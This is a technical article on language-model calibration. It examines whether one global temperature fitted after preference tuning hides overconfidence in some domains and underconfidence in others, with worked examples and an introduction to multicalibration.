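# Does One Temperature After Preference Tuning Hide Overconfidence in Particular Domains?

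## Confidence, calibration and the single-temperature repair

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. When a question has lettered options, the probability of each letter can serve as a measure of the model's confidence in that option. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. This matters when someone acts on the probabilities, for instance by using software that passes doubtful cases to a person.

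Language models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their first stage of training. The later stages, which turn them into assistants, tend to push their probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The main suspected cause is preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which answer is better. A common repair divides all the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, which is the same for every question regardless of subject or language. This often makes the overall calibration error small, but the model can still be too confident in law and have become too cautious in chemistry.

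### From raw scores to probabilities

The raw scores are logits, one for each token the model could produce next. For a four-option question an evaluator takes the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D at the place where the answer is due, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With logits z and temperature T, the probability of option k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_A/T}+e^{z_B/T}+e^{z_C/T}+e^{z_D/T}}$$

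Setting T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the four logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7, so option A gets a probability of 54.6/65.7, or 0.83. At T = 2 the logits shrink to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the same arithmetic gives A only 0.58.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
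| B | 2 | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| C | 1 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| D | 0 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by the same positive number. This cannot change their order, so the model's chosen answers and its accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits guarantees this, which partly explains the method's popularity. The paper also shows that log-probabilities work just as well as logits, so the method can be used by anyone who can see a model's probabilities but not its raw scores.

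### Measuring the error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: a model is perfectly calibrated when, at every confidence level p, a proportion p of its answers are right. Of a hundred answers given at 0.8, eighty should be right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of questions. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help tell a right answer from a wrong one, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

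To check calibration on real data, evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, say) and compute the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

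Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are a bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For example, if 100 answers fall into two bins, one with 60 answers, a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other with 40 answers, a mean confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also reported the signed gap. This is mean confidence minus accuracy, and it is positive when a model is overconfident. In the two-bin example, the signed gap is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07. They asked eleven post-trained models to state their confidence, which averaged 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school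 admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science trivia.

ECE's second limitation matters most here. The formula averages within each bin before taking the absolute value, so overconfidence in one domain can cancel underconfidence in another. If a bin holds equal numbers of history and law questions, all at confidence 0.8, and accuracy is 0.9 on history and 0.7 on law, the bin's accuracy is 0.8 and its error is zero. A pooled ECE, computed on all domains together, cannot reveal this cancellation.

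Papers also differ in how they compute ECE. Guo and colleagues scored only the top answer, in 15 bins of equal width, while other researchers count all four options of each question as separate predictions. When the four probabilities sum to one, mean confidence over all the options is always 0.25, and so is the share of options that are correct. The signed gap between the two is then zero whatever the model does, so it is informative only when computed for the top answer alone.

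### What training does to the probabilities

In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. The training loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, so we should expect the base model to be somewhat calibrated.

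Supervised tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then changes the training goal. In the same project, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then trained to produce answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from its supervised version. Over 96% of the training data was in English, so almost all the preference data came from one language.

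Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It works directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For both methods the ideal end point has a closed form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

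The new probability of answer y to prompt x is the old one, π_ref, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards always rose in proportion to the old log-probabilities, tuning would sharpen the distribution uniformly, and one temperature would undo it exactly. Neither method ensures that rewards follow this pattern across subjects or languages.

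The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both cover one subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's bins lie close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's clearly depart from it. The plots pool all the subjects in the subset and compare the model only before and after post-training, so they cannot show which stage harmed calibration or in which subjects. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

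Outside researchers have therefore had to rely on models with public weights. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six such models on MMLU, counting all four answer options.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 |
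| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every case, by 0.05 to 0.36. These post-trained models had been through several kinds of tuning, so the figures do not isolate the effect of preference tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating it by comparing the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one with supervised tuning and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This is the expected result if the change of training goal is to blame, but it comes from a single small lineage.

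### Where a confidence figure comes from

The probability of the answer token is the most direct source of a confidence estimate, but it depends on the format of the question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got well-calibrated probabilities from large base models when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that the model saw every option and each answer was a single token. Without such a list, the model splits its probability among "George Washington", "Washington" and every other way of writing the same answer.

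An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence without access to its logits by asking the same question several times and counting how often each answer appears. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of difficult exam problems, gives an example in which more than one option may be correct. Four attempts yield "AB", no usable answer, "B" and "AC", so the confidence is 1/2 in A and in B, 1/4 in C and zero in D. By this measure, post-trained GPT-4 was slightly overconfident when its confidence was highest and slightly underconfident when it was lower.

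Most users see a model's confidence stated in words ("I am 80% sure"), which can differ widely from the same model's token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the post-trained Qwen3 (30B) for a percentage on each option in turn, the ECE was 0.68, against 0.14 from the token probabilities of the answer letters. The comparison is loose because the four percentages need not add up to 100. Some earlier studies of other models, however, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Across the six models, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's.

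A fitted temperature directly corrects only the answer-token probability. Agreement among samples depends on the sampling temperature, a separate setting that affects every token of a long answer and that users usually adjust by feel. A stated confidence of "90%" is text the model generates, so dividing the logits changes how often the model writes "90" rather than "80", but it does not turn a 90 into a 75. Adjusting the stated numbers themselves would require a separate correction.

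### Fitting the temperature

Fitting the temperature T requires questions with known answers that the network was not trained on. The network's weights stay fixed. The evaluator computes the log loss for each candidate T and keeps the T with the lowest loss. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option.

If 100 held-out questions all have the earlier logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for answers A to D, and A is correct in 60, B in 20, C in 12 and D in 8, the log loss is 1.27 at T = 1, 1.09 at T = 2 and 1.16 at T = 4. The loss is lowest near T = 1.9, where the probability on A falls to 0.60, from 0.83 at T = 1, and matches the share of questions on which A is correct.

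Finding the best temperature is only slightly harder when logits differ across questions, as they do in real data. Mattei and Loureiro showed that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting the temperature makes the model more confident. This is a real risk with small fitting sets. They trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used such a parameter to test whether a set of forecasts varied too much or too little.

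Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling standard. On a 110-layer image classifier sorting photographs into 100 classes, one temperature cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On news articles in 20 categories, the gain was smaller, from 8.0% to 4.1%. They also tried a separate multiplier for each class, found that the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". This supports using a single temperature, but the evidence concerns classes of images and documents, in networks without preference tuning. The work also assumed that fitting and test data come from the same distribution. Kadavath and colleagues set the precedent for language models by applying T = 2.5 to an RLHF model on several evaluations.

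Mattei and Loureiro showed that, at the best-fitting temperature, the average log loss on the real answers equals the average log loss expected under the adjusted probabilities. Because this condition applies to the whole pool of questions, it can hold even when the loss is higher than expected in law and lower than expected in chemistry.

### Three questions to test

The question in the title can now be split into three.

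Testing whether calibration error differs by domain after preference tuning requires the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each domain for the post-trained model. Preferably, the gaps would also be measured for its base model, since a difference may have existed before the tuning.

Unequal gaps between confidence and accuracy before the repair do not show that one temperature will leave the domains unequally calibrated. Suppose chemistry questions have the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 and an accuracy of 0.58, and history questions have 8, 4, 2 and 0 and an accuracy of 0.83. Before the repair, the top answers have confidences of 0.83 and 0.98, so the gaps are 0.25 and 0.15. Setting T = 2 lowers both confidences to match the accuracies. The test therefore has to come after the repair, on fresh questions, domain by domain. This is a modest version of multicalibration, which requires calibration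 within every group of a chosen collection.

After the repair, a model with an ECE of 0.08 in a domain may be either overconfident or underconfident there. If domains need different temperatures, a global one will usually flatten confidence too little in some and too much in others, so both errors should occur. Only the signed gap between confidence and accuracy can distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because overconfidence lets wrong answers through, while underconfidence leads to needless checks of good ones.

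## Theory: what one temperature can and cannot correct

Whether domains need different temperatures depends on how preference tuning changed the probabilities in each one. If it raised every set of answer probabilities to the same power, a single temperature restores the original probabilities exactly. Theory can describe only the optimum of the training objective, and real runs stop short of it, so theory predicts the kind of error better than its size.

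### Temperature as a power

Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to one. If option A is nine times as likely as option B, a temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to three. Mattei and Loureiro showed that uncertainty on a question never falls as T rises, whether one measures it by entropy (the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is) or by most alternatives.

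An older geometric result shows that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the model's original distribution is the original at some other temperature. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. If a model's only fault on a question is its amount of uncertainty, changing the temperature is therefore the smallest correction possible.

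### When one temperature is enough

RLHF looks for the policy π (the model's distribution over answers) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the average reward and the second is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The objective can be rearranged as β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the distribution proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β) and Z is its normalizing constant. Only the KL term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the closed form that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO.

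Tuning adds r/β to each answer's log-probability. A temperature can undo this only if the reward r is a multiple of the log-probability before tuning, plus a constant.

There is a reason to expect such a reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argued that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They modelled the reward as

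$$r=u+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon$$

where u is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Substituting this into the closed form gives

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,u/\beta}$$

Among answers with equal real usefulness, the last factor is constant and drops out, leaving the old distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. A temperature of T = 1 + α/β restores the original. Suppose the reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and α equals β. The power is then 2, and squaring and rescaling gives 0.86, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. If the first option is right 60% of the time, the tuned model is overconfident by 26 points, and T = 2 removes the error. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) increases the power, but one temperature is still enough if the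 power is the same everywhere.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed how likely each answer was under two base models. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 (405B) and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Going from one standard deviation below the average likelihood difference to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

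In four further preference datasets, base models assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. Unlike the first test, this one does not hold correctness fixed, so part of the excess over 50% may arise because good answers are also more probable. Also, GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets.

The estimates of α are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength. They use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the total.

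The exact repair works for single-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice test, but generally not for free text, because the power in the formula applies to whole answers while a language model's temperature applies to one token at a time. Suppose a reference model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "New York" with 0.25 and "New Delhi" with 0.25. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.67 and "New" with 0.33. Applying T = 2 at each token changes these to 0.59 and 0.41, which does not return "Paris" to 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token example in which raising the temperature over part of its range even makes the complete answers less varied.

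Even for letters, the argument may not apply, because it assumes that the possible responses are equally useful. That assumption is natural for jokes and stories, which Zhang and colleagues had in mind, but an exam question has only one right option. Preference data also consist largely of conversations, so any effect of tuning on the letters A to D is mostly incidental.

### Preference collapse

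Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied the same closed form with a different worry: a tuned model may fail to reproduce the shares in which people prefer different answers. For two answers, let q be the first answer's share of their combined probability. The closed form then gives

$$\frac{q_{\text{tuned}}}{1-q_{\text{tuned}}}=\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\times\frac{q_{\text{reward}}}{1-q_{\text{reward}}}$$

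where q_reward is the preference that the reward implies. Tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by those of the reward model. The distortion remains even if the reward model matches human preferences perfectly, because the reference model's leanings enter the product regardless. If the reference model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, the tuned model does so too. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

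The formula also shows how much the temperature correction depends on whether the reward model agrees with the reference model. In the table below, the reference model always gives the first answer a probability of 0.70.

| Reward model's preference for the first answer | Tuned model | After T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A temperature of 2 recovers the original 0.70 only in the top row. When the reward model is neutral, tuning changes nothing, so the temperature moves the probability away from 0.70. When the reward model disagrees, tuning has cancelled the reference model's preference, and no temperature can restore it.

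In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt. The reference model's relative probabilities for the two were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggested that response length was a cause, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. This explanation does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where the option letters all have the same length.

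Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) later made the connection to multiple-choice tests in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They observed that preference-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one of the four answer letters, whether or not it is correct. They attribute this to training on preference pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's share of the probability above the proportion of people who preferred it, and they argue that the effect spreads to questions outside the training data. This is a plausible explanation of overconfidence in general, but it does not imply that the sharpening exactly raises the base probabilities to a power, or that it is equally strong in every subject.

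### Unequal powers and other rewards

The power 1 + α/β can vary by domain because α can. Raters who cannot check a drug dosage may rely more on familiar phrasing than raters judging a recipe, which would make α larger in specialist fields. The HelpSteer estimates pool all prompts, so we cannot use them to test this. Suppose α/β is 1 in history and 3 in law. Tuning then raises the probabilities to the power 2 in history and 4 in law, and a global temperature of 3 is a compromise between them. If the reference model gave one of two options a probability of 0.70, that option ends up at 0.64 in history and 0.76 in law after tuning and temperature scaling.

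Reward scores may also be more spread out in some domains than in others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that how concentrated the ideal policy is depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, β, and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. Developers usually set β once for a whole training run. If the reward model separates good code from bad by several points but good history essays from bad by a fraction of a point, the same β will let training change the model much more on code than on history essays.

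The resulting differences between logits can be very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper, tested prompts for which a model should choose evenly among several options. Instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the leading option's logit was more than 14 above its rival's. A temperature of about 35 would soften a gap of 14 to a 60:40 split, but on another question with a gap of 4, it would also reduce a 98% preference to 53%. These prompts have no correct answer, so the experiment concerns variety rather than calibration, but using a single temperature causes the same problem in both cases.

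The sharpening argument does not apply to models with supervised tuning alone, because they have no reward that could contain a typicality term. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that such models can end up with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset. If supervised tuning left the probabilities too flat in a domain, that domain needs a temperature below 1.

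The repair also fails when the reward favours answers for reasons unrelated to their old probabilities. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separates this effect from sharpening. Pure sharpening raises the base distribution to some power γ, and a task reward multiplies the result by e^(r/β). Setting T = γ removes the power but leaves a factor of e^(r/(βγ)), so the reward's effect shrinks but doesn't disappear.

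Mittal and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models further on mathematics. For the strongest model, rewarding correct answers beat every form of sharpening on competition problems. On easier problems the two methods were sometimes close. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67% on one benchmark with task rewards and 64% at the best point of a sharpening run, though accuracy in that run later fell to 20%. The study measured accuracy, not calibration, and its rewards came from checking answers rather than from human preferences. Still, the results suggest a simple check for multiple-choice tests, which is to compare the letters the base and tuned models pick. Pure sharpening never changes a model's top option, so if the letters differ on some questions, tuning did more than sharpen.

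Reward models can favor answers that express confidence, whether or not they are correct. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached random confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models. They compared two copies of the same good answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and one with 0 to 3. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the confident copy 2,884 times and the cautious copy 89 times. For bad answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM ranked the good answer above the bad one in 92% of pairs. This fell to 41% when the good answer had a low confidence score and the bad one had a high score.

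The bias was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-tuned model that can serve as a reward model. It preferred the confident copy in about 60% of comparisons, for good and bad answers alike. In a separate test on common-sense questions, models tuned by reinforcement learning or DPO stated high confidence more often than the supervised models they started from.

These findings concern confidence stated in words, which a temperature on the answer letters does not correct. But they suggest how overconfidence could differ between domains even if tuning affects every domain in the same way. If tuning moves confidence to about 90% in every domain, the model is overconfident by 5 points where its accuracy is 85% and by 40 points where its accuracy is 50%.

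### What the fitted temperature balances

When the domains do need different temperatures, the fitting procedure determines where the errors go. Let b = 1/T, let z_ik be the logit of option k on question i, and let y_i be the correct option. The log loss over n questions is

$$L(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_k e^{\,b z_{ik}}-b\,z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

and its first derivative is

$$L'(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_k p_{ik}(b)\,z_{ik}-z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

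where p_ik(b) is the probability of option k at that temperature. The derivative compares the average logit the model expects the correct option to have with the average logit the correct option really has. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, which is why the loss is convex.

The pooled loss is the average of the domain losses L_d, weighted by each domain's share w_d of the fitting questions. At the fitted value b*, the pooled derivative is zero:

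$$\sum_d w_d\,L_d'(b^*)=0$$

Each domain's loss has its own minimum. Suppose law needs more softening than the global temperature provides, so that its minimum lies at a smaller b. The derivative of law's loss is then positive at b*. Since the weighted derivatives sum to zero, some other domain must have a negative derivative, which means that its probabilities are too flat. A global temperature fitted this way therefore cannot leave every domain too sharp or every domain too flat. It falls between the lowest and highest temperatures that the individual domains need.

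For a question with two options, the derivative is the difference between the two logits multiplied by (c − y), where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A domain's derivative is therefore a signed gap that gives more weight to questions whose logits are further apart. The ordinary signed gap, which weights all questions equally, usually but not necessarily has the same sign.

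Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues that avoids this mismatch by choosing the temperature T so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the pooled questions. The domains' ordinary signed gaps, weighted by each domain's share of the questions, then sum to zero, so overconfidence in one domain must again come with underconfidence in another.

### Two domains that cancel

In a hypothetical example, two domains, history and law, have the same number of questions, and every question has two options. The tuned model answers every question with 0.95 confidence. It is right on 90% of the history questions and 60% of the law questions, so its pooled accuracy is 75%.

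If every example has the same logits, log loss is lowest when confidence equals pooled accuracy. The global temperature is therefore the log-odds of the original confidence, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, divided by the log-odds of the pooled accuracy, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099, which is about 2.68. Replacing 75% with a domain's own accuracy, 90% or 60%, gives the temperature that domain needs.

| | History | Law | Pooled |
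|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Confidence before the repair | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Signed gap before | +5 points | +35 points | +20 points |
| Confidence at T = 2.68 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Signed gap after | −15 points | +15 points | 0 |
| Temperature the domain needs | 1.34 | 7.26 | |

The pooled ECE falls from 0.20 to zero because the errors in the two domains cancel. Law improves but remains overconfident by 15 points. History gets worse, going from 5 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident.

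Log loss is less likely than ECE to hide the remaining miscalibration. It falls from 0.787 to 0.562 with the global temperature and would fall to 0.499 with a separate temperature for each domain, so the global temperature achieves about 78% of the possible gain. An evaluator who compares both fits on fresh questions will notice the difference, but pooled ECE alone gives no reason to make that comparison.

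The zero also depends on the mix of questions staying the same, as Guo and colleagues assumed. If a law firm deploys this model and asks only about law, the model will report 75% confidence and be right 60% of the time, an ECE of 0.15. If the firm's software accepts every answer above 70% confidence, it will accept 400 wrong answers out of 1,000, rather than the 250 implied by the reported confidence. Every 10 percentage points added to law's share of the questions raise the overall signed gap by 3 points, from −15 when all the questions are about history to +15 when all are about law.

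An uneven fitting set leaves the smaller domain more miscalibrated. If history makes up 90% of the fitting questions, pooled accuracy is 87% and the global temperature is only 1.55. Confidence becomes 87% in both domains. The pooled error is again zero, but history is underconfident by 3 points and law is overconfident by 27.

In this example, the logits are the same in both domains, so any formula that uses only the model's probabilities, however flexible, gives both the same output and cannot calibrate both. The correction has to use the question's domain or, as some adaptive temperatures do, the question itself. A domain becomes a problem when the same logits go with a different accuracy there than in other domains. Low accuracy alone does not make it one, as the earlier example of chemistry and history showed.

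### Errors that remain within a domain

Giving each domain its own temperature fixes the example completely because all the questions within a domain are alike. Questions in real domains vary more. Suppose that half of the questions in a domain have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80%, while the other half have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 75%. The more confident half needs a temperature of 2.1, and the less confident half needs 0.37. A single temperature of about 1.88 minimizes log loss, but it leaves the more confident half overconfident by 3 percentage points and the less confident half underconfident by 20. The fitted temperature is closer to what the more confident half needs because that half's logits are further apart. As a result, the domain as a whole is underconfident by more than 8 points.

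Such errors of shape can arise in very simple settings. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, analysed a standard linear classifier for two classes whose data follow bell curves with different means and variances. If ℓ is the classifier's log-odds for one class, the correct log-odds are

$$a\ell^2+b\ell+c$$

Temperature scaling has only the middle term. The squared term lets the strength of the correction change with confidence, and the constant c lets the correction favour one class regardless of confidence. When the two variances are equal, the squared term disappears but the constant can remain.

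For a language model, a constant of this kind could represent a bias toward a particular letter. Suppose tuning added 1 to the logit of option A on every question. If A would otherwise be tied with one other option, the model gives A 73%, and T = 2 lowers this only to 62%, not to the correct 50%. Removing the bias requires subtracting something from A's logit, which can change the top answer. Among linear methods, only temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep the top answer the same, so no linear method can both provide that guarantee and correct this error.

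Richer adjustments also need more data. With four options, using a separate multiplier and constant for each letter requires fitting 8 numbers, and using a full matrix with constants requires fitting 20. Berta and colleagues use penalties that keep these numbers close to the plain temperature solution when there are few questions to fit on.

Raising the temperature also cannot lower the top answer's probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. If a domain consists of two-option questions built around popular misconceptions and the model gets 40% of them right, it stays overconfident by at least 10 points. The fitted temperature then grows without limit, and the model's probabilities become useless for telling one question from another. Fixing the error requires changing the model's answers, through further training or an adjustment that can reverse the order of the options.

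In principle, further training can remove much of the miscalibration that a single temperature leaves. Xiao, Hou and colleagues defined a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach while remaining perfectly calibrated. A network below this threshold can in theory become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and they judged that preference-tuned models are usually below it. But their calibration measures are pooled across domains, so overconfidence in one domain could cancel out underconfidence in another.

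Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a domain. In the example, law has its own temperature of 7.26, and its confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Suppose half the questions are on contract law, with 70% accuracy, and half are on tax law, with 50%. If confidence is 60% in both, the model is underconfident by 10 points on contract law and overconfident by 10 on tax law. Giving each its own temperature would correct these two gaps, but the same questions could also be divided by language or format, and each division may reveal gaps that average out in the others.

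## Calibration within every group: definition, guarantees and sampling noise

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on several divisions of the same questions at once, such as by subject, language and format. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for predictions about people. For example, a lender's scores may be right on average for a poor community but far too low for the members who would repay. For a language model, each question takes the place of a person, and the prediction is whether the model's top answer is right.

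### The definition

Let x_i be the model's confidence in its answer to question i, and p_i* the true probability that the answer is right, given the information available. For a group S and a confidence level v, let S_v be the questions in S that the model answers with confidence v. The model is α-calibrated on S if, at every level v,

$$\Bigl|\,\frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{i\in S_v}(x_i-p_i^*)\Bigr|\le\alpha$$

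after leaving out at most a share α of the questions in S. This exemption covers confidence levels that hold very few questions. The model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the collection holds only the full set of questions.

If the collection includes law questions and Spanish questions and α is 0.05, then 75% to 85% of the law answers given with 0.8 confidence must be right. The same range applies to the Spanish answers given with 0.8 confidence. At every other confidence level, the accuracy of each group must also be within 0.05 of the stated confidence.

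A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's signed gap be close to zero. Before the repair, the earlier example domain with errors of shape had mean confidence and accuracy both at 77.5%, so its signed gap was zero even though the model was off by 15 points at both confidence levels.

A model can be calibrated on every possible group only if it predicts perfectly. Otherwise, the questions it gets wrong form a group on which any confidence above zero is too high. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that a simple computation can identify before the answers are known, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes.

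### Patching the predictions

Their algorithm corrects one cell at a time, where a cell is the set of questions in one group at one confidence level:

1. Start with a confidence of 0.5 on every question, or with the confidences of an existing model.
2. Look for a sufficiently large cell in which mean confidence and accuracy differ by more than the tolerance.
3. Add the difference to the confidence of every question in that cell.
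4. Repeat until no such cell remains.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of English law, Spanish law, English history and Spanish history questions. The model answers 70%, 40%, 75% and 75% of them correctly, respectively, so its pooled accuracy is 65%, and a global temperature has set its confidence to 0.65 on every question. The listed groups are law, history, English and Spanish.

| Patch | Cell | New confidence | Fall in mean squared error |
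|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | History at 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | Spanish at 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | Law at 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

The first patch calibrates law as a whole, but the third undoes that calibration. Once the Spanish law questions have moved to 0.40, the only law questions left at 0.55 are the English ones, which the model answers correctly 70% of the time, so the algorithm has to patch law a second time.

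With overlapping groups, such returns could in principle go on forever. They do not, because every patch lowers the same quantity, the squared error. Take a cell of m questions whose accuracy exceeds its mean confidence by δ (a negative δ means overconfidence). The differences p_i* − x_i in the cell then add up to mδ. Adding δ to each confidence changes the total squared error by

$$\sum_{i}(p_i^*-x_i)^2-\sum_{i}(p_i^*-x_i-\delta)^2=2\delta\cdot m\delta-m\delta^2=m\delta^2$$

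so the error falls by δ² for each question in the cell. If a patch pushes a confidence above 1 or below 0, the algorithm moves it back to the limit, which only brings it closer to the truth.

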